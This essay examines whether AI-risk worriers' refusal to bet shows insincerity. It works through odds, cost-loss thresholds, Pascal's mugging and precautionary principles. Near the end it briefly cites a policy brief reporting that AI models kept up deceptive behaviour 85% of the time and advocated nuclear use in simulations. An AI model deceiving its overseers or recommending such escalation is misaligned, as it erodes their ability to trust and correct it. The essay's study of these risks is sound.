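# Belief, Advocacy and Precaution in Demands to Bet on AI Risk

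## What a demand to bet assumes about a warning

A demand to bet is a challenge to someone to stake money on a view they have stated, where refusing counts as evidence that they do not hold it. Economists who favour wagers have long made this demand of pundits, and more recently of people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Critics often call these people "doomers".

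One such exchange took place in August 2026. The science writer Tom Chivers had said that his median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, but that he also saw a non-trivial tail risk that it would kill everyone. He thought that betting on a fall in the market would be a terrible idea if the boom came and pointless if everyone died. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted him in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* and disagreed. He replied that worriers could spend 5,000 or 10,000 a year on put options (contracts that pay when prices fall), which in many of the bad scenarios would pay off well before everyone dies. Few worriers buy them, and Cowen concluded that this is perhaps because "deep down" they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

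### The argument in four steps

Cowen's reply has the same shape as most demands to bet:

1. The speaker claims X.
2. Anyone who believes X would take a bet on X.
3. The speaker declines to bet on X.
4. So the speaker does not believe X.

The conclusion follows from the second and third lines. The first line makes the conclusion a criticism, because a person who claims X without believing it is either insincere or confused. People who dislike the argument usually attack the second line by saying that a believer might have no spare money or might not trust the other party to pay. But nobody can judge what a believer in X would do without knowing what X is, and the argument works only if X is the same claim in every line.

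In the August exchange, the warning and the bet did not involve quite the same claim. Chivers asserted a small chance of extinction, whereas a put option pays if the market falls. To connect the two, Cowen needed a further premise, that the disaster would show up in prices while people could still collect. That premise is plausible for many scenarios, and a worrier who accepts it owes Cowen an answer, but it was not part of Chivers's remark. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the columnist Yglesias (2026) summarized the worriers' basic view as that AI will become transformative and that this has a nontrivial chance of leading to human extinction. In his account, optimists label everyone with such concerns a doomer and then wonder why the doomers do not act like people who believe the world is doomed.

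Everyday versions of the demand make the same switch. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) opens with the question of why anyone would pay into a pension when there is a more than 10% chance that everybody dies. Someone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction also sees a 90% chance of being alive to need the pension. Bryan Caplan, an economist who has made a long series of public bets, goes further. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he argues that if doomers took their own view seriously, they would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years. That would be sensible for someone nearly certain that the end is close, but someone who thinks it a one-in-ten possibility would most likely be left with large debts.

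### Why people ask for a stake

Still, people can have respectable motives for demanding a bet. Someone who makes a frightening statement risks little and may gain attention, and listeners have few ways to tell whether the speaker means it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that there is a question of "whether people believe what they say", and that for some the talk of extinction may be partly a marketing strategy.

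Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's colleague, gave the classic defence of betting in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He was writing about Nate Silver, an election forecaster whom the public editor of the New York Times had rebuked for offering a bet to a critic. Tabarrok argued that a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs someone who knows what he is talking about, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. He later added, in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, that a tax on loose claims also reduces their supply, because the prospect of paying makes people think more carefully. Caplan writes in Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets* that he wants to separate thinkers who state their views clearly from those who exaggerate, stay vague and then treat every event as a vindication. Even Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, which argues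 that nobody can hedge against extinction, grants that this wish for accountability is understandable.

Agreeing on a bet also requires the two sides to say what they disagree about. Caplan summed up his dispute with Holden Karnofsky, who suspects that AI will transform the global economy for good or ill, and then dismissed his own summary as "vague poetry". The terms set out in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* concern measurable things such as real gross world product by the end of 2044. People who warn about AI have sometimes needed this discipline. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Wennerberg (2026) complains that one safety researcher mentioned the possible death of all humans as if it were a fun fact, while another buried it under dry qualifiers. If listeners then misunderstand the claim, the speaker is partly at fault.

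### Credence, odds and the break-even probability

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 (or as a percentage). Odds compare what a bettor stands to lose with what she stands to win. Suppose that she stakes 1 on an event and wins 4 if it happens. With credence p in the event, her expected gain is

4 × p − 1 × (1 − p),

which comes to zero when p is 0.2. So 20% is the break-even probability of this bet, the credence at which she would be indifferent to it. For any stake S and winnings W, the break-even probability is S / (S + W).

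The figure shows that a refusal may mean little. Someone who sincerely believes that disaster has a 10% chance would expect to lose half a unit by staking 1 to win 4, so her refusal is consistent with her stated belief. If offered the opposite side, she should bet against the disaster, staking 4 to win 1 if it does *not* happen, because she would expect to gain half a unit. Tabarrok made the same point on Marginal Revolution about Silver, whose model then favoured Obama at between 3 and 4 to 1. Silver should accept either side at those odds, and a coin toss could settle which, so the wager tests whether he believes his own estimate.

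This arithmetic assumes that the bettor cares only about expected money and that the offer doesn't change her opinion. The second assumption can fail. Rabinowicz and Eriksson observe in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* that whether a person takes a bet depends on her credence after someone proposes it, which may differ from her credence now. For example, if a stranger is eager to bet a large sum, she might suspect that he knows something she doesn't.

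According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, a bet on an event that nobody could verify cannot reveal a person's probability for that event. Human extinction comes close to this case, because nobody would be left to settle the bet or spend the winnings.

A prepaid bet avoids the problem by reversing the order of payment. The sceptic pays first, and the pessimist, who has the use of the money in the meantime, repays it with a premium if the world survives. Suppose the sceptic pays 100 today in return for 200 in ten years. Leaving interest aside, the pessimist breaks even if the probability of disaster is 50%, since 100 = 200 × (1 − 0.5). If she thinks the probability is only 10%, she should promise to repay no more than about 111, and ordinary interest over ten years could easily exceed that premium. The sceptic also has to trust her to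 have the money at the end. Caplan (2017) announced a bet of this type with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, to run until 2030. Such bets are therefore possible, but how much they reveal depends heavily on their terms.

### Five things a warning can assert

The plainest warning is a flat forecast such as "AI will kill everyone by 2040." Posters carried by the protest group Stop AI come close with "AI will kill us all", and Wennerberg credits them with at least being clear. A prepaid bet is a good test of a dated forecast like the first. Someone who is sure of it should accept almost any repayment terms, so her refusal of generous ones would support the doubters. But the posters give no date, so the world's survival to any particular year wouldn't prove them wrong, and a bettor would first have to ask the protesters for a deadline.

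Other speakers state a probability, such as "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years." In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar estimate, putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". People in the field call such a number a p(doom). The right test of sincerity is a bet at the stated odds, here 1 to win 9, with the speaker willing to take either side. A bet at even odds tests only whether the speaker thinks the chance is above 50%, which he never claimed. The outcome would also settle little about the number. Someone who says 10% gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the decade, and someone who says 1% gives it a 99% chance, so survival would favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

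A bet on a probability also needs the right event and the right date, and both are easily lost. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's words exactly but a few lines later restates them as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The Irish Times gives the same date and attributes the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. That description fits Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned and who had spoken of the end of the decade without giving a number. The reports seem to have merged the two men's statements into one that neither had made. The date matters to a bettor because a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years puts only between 3% and 4% before the start of 2030. The event can be just as unclear. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly given a 25% chance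 of things going "really, really badly", but bettors could not settle that without a definition. Caplan and Yudkowsky had to write one for their bet. Under the terms in Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth.

Coxon himself made only the weaker claim that "AI could kill everyone." Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes him as saying that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. (Strictly, this is a claim about what those people believe, and asking them would test it better than any bet on extinction.) No single bet can test a claim that something "could" happen. Declining to stake 1 to win 4 shows only that one's credence is at or below 20%, and declining to stake 1 to win 99 shows only that it is at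 or below 1%, which is still compatible with believing that extinction is possible. A sceptic can fairly reply that a claim so hard to prove wrong tells the listener very little, and ask for a probability, which he needs to set the odds.

Other warnings are conditional, such as "AI will kill everyone unless governments stop companies from building superhuman systems." *Red teaming existential risk from AI* reproduces a passage from Time magazine in which Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances is that everyone on Earth will die. His 2025 book with Nate Soares has the condition in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An ordinary bet on extinction fits this claim badly, because the speaker loses her money if the world heeds her. A bet on disaster would fit better if both sides agreed to cancel and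 refund it should governments step in. Yudkowsky's wager with Caplan has no such clause. If nobody has built a superhuman system by 2030, he will owe Caplan the money, even though what he wrote in Time could still be true.

Finally, some warnings are about what people should do, such as "Whatever the exact odds, companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them." A speaker can move from giving a number to making a claim of this sort. Smith reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once put the risk of extinction at about 2% and more recently called it "big enough to take seriously". The 2% is a credence, and with a date attached it would give a bettor odds to work with. The later phrase is a judgment that the risk deserves attention, and no event could settle a bet on it. Two people could agree on 2% and still disagree about whether that is big enough, because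 the answer also depends on how bad the harm would be and what it would take to guard against it.

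## When a small probability justifies precaution

Weather forecasters have worked out in detail when a small risk is worth guarding against, because their customers often have to decide whether to protect themselves against bad weather that will probably not come.

### The cost-loss model

Their simplest tool is the cost-loss model. According to Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Thompson apparently first proposed it in 1950, although Ångström had derived something similar for plain yes-or-no forecasts in 1922. A decision maker faces a harm that would cost her L. She can buy protection for C, and she pays that price whether or not the harm comes. If the harm has probability p, going unprotected costs her p × L on average. So if the protection is complete, she should buy it when

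p × L > C, or in other words p > C / L.

The ratio C / L is her action threshold, the lowest probability of harm at which the precaution is worth its cost. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates from real businesses, and most are low. They are about 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards, 1% to 12% for loading fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. An orchard owner who protects her trees at a 5% chance of bad weather still expects good weather. She would turn down an even-money bet on a bad night, even though she believes frost is a real risk.

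Most precautions work only in part. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, therefore divide the loss into a part that protection can prevent and a part that the user will suffer anyway. Only the preventable part should affect her decision. If a measure removes a share r of the loss, the threshold becomes

C / (r × L).

With AI, r would usually be the share of the risk that a safeguard removes. In this model, halving the chance of a disaster is worth as much as halving the damage, since either halves p × L.

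The rule assumes that the probabilities are reliable, so that events with a stated chance of 2% happen about 2% of the time. It also needs costs and losses on a common scale, and Zhu and colleagues concede that dollar amounts cannot capture the loss of life. Richardson instead bases the scale on the user's preferences. The user gives the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. The value of any other outcome is the chance of the best outcome at which she would be equally willing to take that outcome or a gamble between the best and the worst. For AI, one might ask for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept rather than wait ten years for the technology's benefits. If her answer is 1%, then 1% is her threshold for a ten-year delay that would remove the whole risk. Other people will give other answers, and the model provides no way to decide which is right.

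### One precaution and one bet

Suppose a precaution costs 1, the disaster would cost 100, and the precaution halves the risk. The precaution is then worth taking if the probability of disaster without it is above 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%.

Someone whose credence in the disaster is 5% should support the precaution, because by her estimate it saves 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average and costs 1. If a critic then offers her an even-odds bet on the disaster, with a stake of 1, her expected result is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. She should refuse, even if she could be certain of collecting her winnings. Anyone whose credence lies between 2% and 50% should likewise support the precaution and refuse the bet. Both choices follow from the person's stated credence, so the refusal gives the critic no reason to doubt her.

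Defenders of betting can rightly answer that a precaution is itself a kind of bet. Someone who takes this one gives up 1 for certain and saves 50 if it makes the difference it promises, a net gain of 49. She is staking 1 to win 49, so she breaks even at a probability of 1 / (1 + 49), the same 2%. Edward Epstein, a pioneer of probability forecasting, drew this connection in the 1960s. In Wilks's account of his work, a forecast probability is fit to act on only if it would make a fair bet when converted into odds. By the same reasoning, a worrier who thinks the precaution worthwhile should also like a bet on disaster at 49 to 1, if she could collect. Even odds are a much worse deal, and she may turn them down but still be willing to bet at 49 to 1.

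A person can therefore consistently support the precaution and refuse the bet if their credence falls within a certain range. The cost and effect of the measure set the lower end of that range, and the odds on offer set the upper end. In the table, the loss stays at 100 and the other values vary.

| Precaution | Action threshold | Stake 1 to win 1 (break-even 50%) | Stake 1 to win 4 (break-even 20%) | Stake 1 to win 19 (break-even 5%) |
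|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, removes all of the risk | 1% | 1% to 50% | 1% to 20% | 1% to 5% |
| Costs 1, removes half | 2% | 2% to 50% | 2% to 20% | 2% to 5% |
| Costs 5, removes half | 10% | 10% to 50% | 10% to 20% | none |
| Costs 1, removes a twentieth | 20% | 20% to 50% | none | none |
| Costs 25, removes half | 50% | none | none | none |

Better odds lower the top of the range, and a more expensive or less effective precaution raises the bottom. In some cells the order reverses, so the bet becomes worthwhile at a lower credence than the precaution does. If the precaution costs 5 and the bet pays 19 to 1, someone with a credence of 7% should take the bet and oppose the precaution. Her choices would be consistent, even though she would be betting on a disaster while opposing a measure to prevent it.

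These figures apply to a risk-neutral decision maker. Richardson thinks that most users are probably risk-averse, and that risk-averse people should pay for protection at probabilities lower than C / L, because the average loss understates how much one very large loss hurts them. Risk aversion also makes a bet attractive if it pays out in a bad year when the bettor needs the money, which is the appeal of Cowen's put options.

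### Why most sound warnings come to nothing

A low threshold produces many false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this to explain why the body's defences, such as pain, vomiting and panic, so often seem excessive. Suppose a noise might be a lion, and running away uses 100 calories while being attacked would mean losing 10,000. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Someone who runs at a 1% chance will run unnecessarily 99 times in 100. Nesse regards these responses as normal, and people accept false alarms from smoke detectors for the same reason, which is that missing a real threat would do much more harm.

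Public warnings work in the same way. Suppose there are fifty dangers, each with a well-calibrated probability of 2%, a possible loss of 100 and a precaution that costs 1 and prevents the whole loss. Taking all fifty precautions costs 50 and averts, on average, one disaster worth 100. The policy therefore gains 50 on average, even though about 49 of the 50 warnings are not followed by a disaster. If each precaution prevented only half of the loss, the policy would break even, because 2% would then be the threshold. At a probability of 5%, these less effective precautions would again be worth taking. Every twenty would cost 20 and save 50 on average, although about 19 of the twenty warnings would look mistaken afterwards.

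However, the share of someone's warnings that turn out to be false alarms doesn't directly show her threshold for warning. Roulston and Smith (2004) point out in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* that someone who warns at 2% or more will also warn at 30% and at 90%. If her probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, only 49% of her warnings will be false alarms.

Roulston and Smith use the model to defend the boy in Aesop's fable. They suppose that each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work worth $10 each, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding therefore costs $60 and could save $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as nine in ten of his shouts could then be false alarms without his having lied, but the villagers in the fable stop coming after two or three.

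Impatience with false alarms matters because a warning doesn't protect people who ignore it. Roulston and Smith model this by letting the share of people who respond fall as false alarms increase. In the simplest version of their model, when the precaution costs very little compared with the loss, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning jumps to about 58%. They note that this is close to the 60% the UK Met Office was using for its early warnings of severe weather. So someone who warns about AI may have to choose between warning whenever precaution is worthwhile and keeping people's attention for later warnings. Roulston and Smith recommend giving people the probability and letting them decide, since choosing between "wolf" and "no wolf" for them involves a hidden guess about what they stand to lose and how many false alarms they will tolerate. This is a reason to state an explicit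 probability, such as 5%, instead of a slogan such as "AI will kill us all".

### What would count against such a warner

If every failed warning could be excused this way, nobody could ever catch a bad forecaster, so sceptics are right to be wary of the excuse. When a danger is repeated, forecasters can be judged by their track record. If someone issues fifty independent warnings at 2% and none comes true, that is little evidence for or against her, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have such a run 36% of the time. After about 150 such warnings, the chance of a run like that drops below 5%, and her listeners should start to think that her probabilities are too high. This test is easy to run on rain forecasts because there are so many of them. Wilks mentions one set of about 12,000 American rain forecasts from half a year.

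There is no comparable record for extinction, because anyone alive to check the record can have seen only false alarms. Yarrow Bouchard made a version of this complaint in the discussion under *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, 2026), a short essay by a philosopher who thinks that even a 1% chance of a sufficiently dangerous technology calls for precaution. Bouchard calls the claim that there is a 2% chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a decade unfalsifiable, because anyone who made it could still think she was right if the technology didn't arrive.

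But other evidence can count against a warner who claims 5%. She presumably has reasons for the figure, such as expecting AI systems to become harder to control as they grow more capable. If research undermines those reasons and she never changes the figure, listeners may suspect that it was never an estimate. She should also welcome a bet in which she stakes 1 to win 99, as long as it would pay while she could still use the money. If she refuses and can give no practical reason, a critic has better grounds for doubting her than if she had refused a bet at even odds. And if she calls a precaution cheap but objects as soon as she has to pay a share of it, she probably doesn't think it is worth the price.

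### Tiny probabilities and Pascal's mugging

A harder objection is that the model seems to justify too much. As L grows, C / (r × L) shrinks towards zero, so if a disaster is bad enough, almost any probability will justify almost any sacrifice.

The standard illustration is a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, which Bostrom (2009) turned into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. He thinks there is only one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has magic powers and will keep his word. But if Pascal maximizes expected value, he should hand over the wallet for any promise of more than 10 quadrillion happy days, and the mugger can promise as many as he likes.

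Philosophers call a decision theory *fanatical* if it always prefers some tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good to a certain, modest one. Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to avoid. Hayden Wilkinson, who has defended fanaticism, stresses how strange the alternatives are. If you always accept a slightly lower chance of winning in return for a vastly larger prize, enough of these trades will take you from a certain good to the mugger's offer. To avoid that, you must at some point refuse a trade that barely lowers your chances and vastly increases the prize. Bradley Monton holds instead that people may ignore probabilities that are small enough. He then has to say how small, and to explain what happens when many negligible risks add up to a serious one.

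As another remedy, the economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability of any hypothesis that gives one person influence over an enormous number of others. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could also penalize hypotheses probable enough to deserve attention.

People who worry about AI usually reply that they are not talking about tiny probabilities. Altman's 2% is 200 trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger, and Hubinger's figure is more than five times higher than Altman's. A cutoff high enough to discard 2% would also mean that many orchard owners should leave their trees unprotected. The argument doesn't need astronomical stakes either. If AI has a 5% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, a measure that halves the risk saves 200 million lives in expectation, without counting anyone who might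 be born later. Someone who thinks 5% is far too high disagrees with the worrier about the evidence, and a paradox about infinitesimal chances doesn't help resolve that disagreement.

I think this reply succeeds for p, but the same problem can arise for r. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour's mugger gives up magic and cites research on existential risk. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so some ten quadrillion people could still live if humanity survives. On those figures, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion is worth ten million lives in expectation. A fundraiser could use that calculation to demand a fortune for a project that would almost certainly change nothing, and the demand would be just as Pascalian if the risk itself were 5%.

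This objection applies most to individual donors and campaigners, since each has only a minute chance of making the difference. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* replies that working on such causes is not fundamentally different from voting in an election, where a single ballot is also very unlikely to be decisive. That seems a reasonable answer for people who contribute a little to a large effort, but not for a project whose total effect is minute. The objection doesn't arise for a government, which can judge a safety law by everything the law would achieve.

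### What the precaution costs and whether it works

Chappell's essay illustrates how much depends on C and r. He argues that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, and that we cannot be confident humanity would survive it for long. He concludes that the risk calls for urgent research and precautionary measures.

Chappell's 1%, however, is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that it kills everyone. If superintelligence had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the probability of disaster would be 0.5%, which is below the 2% threshold in the example above. At that level, a measure that halves the risk is worth taking only if it costs less than a quarter of a unit. Chappell's argument therefore works best for cheap measures, and he leaves open what form the response should take. Research is the easiest to defend. It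 costs little compared with halting development, and better information makes false alarms rarer without making anyone less safe, a benefit Nesse notes for the body's alarms.

One commenter on the essay, fergusq, disputed the probability but said his other objections would stand even at 1%. He thought most safety research has no measurable effect on the risk, because nobody can study a technology that does not yet exist. He also thought a blanket ban on AI research would be harmful and impossible to end, since it would prevent the research that might show when to lift it. In the model's terms, he thinks r is close to zero for research and C is very high for a ban.

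The value of r alone can decide whether a measure is justified. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 100, a measure that removes half of the risk has a threshold of 2%, and one that removes a twentieth has a threshold of 20%. A measure that removes less than a hundredth would not be justified even if disaster were certain. Estimates of r for a pause or a licensing law rest largely on judgment, and they may change with time. Safeguards could work better once engineers know what kind of system they must control, which is a reason to wait unless the measure has to be in place before the system exists.

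A precaution can also create risks. A pause that binds only careful companies might let careless ones take the lead, and a delay might postpone technology that would have stopped a pandemic. Suppose the measure in the example adds one percentage point to the chance of an equally bad disaster. This adds an expected loss of 1, which brings the total expected loss from the measure to 2 and raises the threshold to 4%. The worrier with a credence of 5% should still support it. If the measure adds two points, the threshold is 6% and she should oppose it, even though her opinion of AI hasn't changed.

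The largest loss from a precaution may be the benefits that people would go without. Chivers expected AI to boost the economy enormously, and anyone who agrees with him should count a long delay as a serious loss, particularly if the boom would have brought new medicines. Suppose that the loss comes to 25 on the same scale. A measure that halves the risk is then justified only if the probability of disaster is above 50%, as in the last row of the table, which is also the threshold for taking an even-odds bet. Anyone who supports the measure should therefore also accept the bet, if she could collect on it. The more drastic the measure a warner asks for, the higher the credence she needs to justify it, and the fairer it is to ask whether she really holds it.

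## Precaution when the probability is unknown

People can apply an action threshold only if they have a credence to compare with it. Some who take AI risk seriously have only a wide range in mind, such as 1% to 30%, and some of their critics agree that nobody can estimate the probability reliably.

### Why the estimates are so unreliable

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction by AI to a sceptic. She could count similar cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents. She could also reason from a theory, as astronomers do when they use physics and observations of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often very large asteroids strike. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a comparable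 past event nor a reliable theory for human extinction by AI, so the forecaster has only her own judgment.

Those judgments differ widely. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, yet the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 still ran from 0.25% to 12%. The experts' median was 3%, while the median among "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting other events, was 0.38%.

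A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that the first never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the second forecaster is better, and under a different rule about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone noticing. More data about today's AI wouldn't help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that a trend line based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear.

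Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these numbers. They favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or rare events can still be useful for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. A reader of their original essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

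The reader has a point, because unreliable probabilities undermine a calculation against restrictions as much as one in favour of them. But this does not undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the burden of proof, which is that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone can hold that view without thinking the risk is small.

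### "We cannot know" and "it will be fine"

In 2023, Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, and that nobody had foreseen those of the printing press. He called extinction by AI a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and said society should go ahead with AI. He later made a different argument, citing the fact that people worried about AI had not bought put options as evidence against them.

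In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) accuses Tyler Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to suppose that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what to expect.

Alexander then considers two ways to strengthen Cowen's argument. The first is to point out that none of the hundred or so major inventions so far has killed everyone. But one could equally count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded a human ancestor, and by Alexander's account the ancestor died out every time. Counting inventions suggests a risk near 0% and counting species suggests one near 100%, so a person has to argue for one comparison over the other. The second way is to argue that extinction is unlikely because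 it is only one of many possible futures. Alexander replies that the starship's crew might also be traders, missionaries or scientists, and that thinking of more harmless possibilities doesn't make the deadly one less probable.

Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, who didn't promise that all would be well. In the passages Alexander quotes, Cowen also argues that long discussion of an unknowable future makes people too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than adaptation, and he points out that people were right, on balance, to go ahead with fire. This argument for going ahead by default is better than the fallacy, but it works only if AI resembles fire in the ways that matter, and a person who is completely uncertain about AI can't claim to know that it does.

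Alexander puts the chance of extinction at 33% and expects that humanity will probably survive. He avoids the opposite and equally bad inference, from "we cannot know" to "it will kill us".

Cowen's 2023 view that nobody can foresee how AI will go is also hard to reconcile with his later demand for a stake. If he is right, a sensible person who worries about AI may have no firm odds, and without odds she can't tell whether a put option is cheap. Cowen could answer that he is testing people who do claim to foresee the outcome, but that wouldn't apply to someone who says only that the danger is real and its size unknown.

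### Choosing by the worst outcome

Such a person can still make decisions, because some decision rules don't require probabilities. Under the best known, *maximin*, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls made the rule famous by arguing that people would follow it if they had to choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it.

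In the table below, 0 stands for extinction and 100 for the best future that AI could bring.

| Option | AI proves controllable | AI proves uncontrollable | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at full speed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Build slowly, with checks | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Pause until safeguards exist | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Under maximin, the pause is the best choice because 60 is the highest figure in the last column. Someone who maximized expected value would decide based on the probability that AI proves uncontrollable. She would build at full speed if it was below 25%, build slowly if it was between 25% and 50%, and pause if it was above 50%. A follower of maximin would pause even if the probability was one in a million, and even if success at full speed was worth 10,000 instead of 100.

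A related idea is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to forgo precautions. Governments adopted a version of this in the Rio Declaration of 1992. In the strong form, a lack of certainty is itself a reason to take precautions, so if we cannot rule out serious harm, we must act to prevent it. The UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982 comes close to this, since it calls for activities not to proceed when their possible harmful effects are not fully understood.

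Under the weak principle, an AI company cannot justify opposing a safety law solely on the grounds that nobody has proved its systems are dangerous. It can still oppose the law as too expensive. The demand that companies prove their systems safe before release depends on something closer to the strong principle, which is much more contentious.

### When the worst case should decide

Few people would live by maximin, since almost any journey could end in a fatal accident. Rawls thought the rule reasonable only in special circumstances. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, adapted Rawls's conditions in 2006 to defend a limited precautionary principle. On his account, people may reasonably let the worst case decide if:

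1. they have no probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have;
2. they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept; and
4. the threats they are considering are realistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor, though they oppose restrictions, have made a good case that AI catastrophe meets the condition about probabilities. But the condition doesn't hold for someone who puts the risk at 10% and trusts that figure. That person should compare the figure with an action threshold and doesn't need maximin. Extinction is also plainly an unacceptable outcome.

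The claim that people care little about the possible gains is harder to defend. A healthy person with a comfortable life might not much mind settling for 60 instead of 100, but a patient whose disease AI might help cure would mind a great deal, as would anyone who shares Chivers's hope of an enormous boom. The condition is easier to meet for a short delay, which postpones most of the gains, than for a permanent ban, which gives them up. The cautious option must also secure the minimum of 60, and a pause by one company does not do that if its rivals carry on.

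Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate policy, observes that scholars who disagree about much else agree that precaution requires a realistic threat, not a "far-fetched fantasy". Without this condition, the principle would require defences against alien invasion.

One way to apply precaution when the probability is unknown is to ask for evidence of how the harm would come about. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) mentions evidence that AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and a study in which models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Lohn stresses that experts still don't know how real crises would develop or how far people would defer to an AI's advice. So there is some evidence for individual steps towards a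 disaster, but none for the whole sequence. That seems enough to treat the threat as more than fantasy, though someone who insists on evidence for every step could reasonably disagree.

Calling a threat realistic partly brings back the probabilities that the approach was meant to do without, because it implies that the threat isn't too improbable. But a person can be confident that a risk is more than one in a million without knowing whether it is 1% or 30%. Other philosophers doubt that a single rule could capture good precaution. *There is no core to precaution (2009)* challenges Gardiner's claim to have found such a core, and proposes that a variety of precautionary practices in navigation better matches people's intuitions.

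### Risks on both sides

The best-known criticism of the strong principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who points out that every option usually carries risks. If regulators keep a new drug off the market because it might harm people, patients may die without it. Applied consistently, the strong principle rules out both approving and banning the drug, so it gives the regulators no guidance.

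The table shows how easily this happens. Suppose there might be a pandemic that will kill everyone unless advanced AI arrives in time to stop it. The worst outcome of a pause is then 0, the same as for building at full speed, so a follower of maximin no longer has a reason to prefer the pause. She could weigh the two dangers against each other if she knew their probabilities, but maximin was meant for decisions made when probabilities are unknown.

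The philosopher Neil Manson attributes part of the trouble with the precautionary principle to vague wording. Any version of the principle has to specify which harms count, how much evidence is needed and what people should do in response, and advocates often leave at least one of these unclear. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, the principle defeats itself, because any precaution could possibly cause a catastrophe too.

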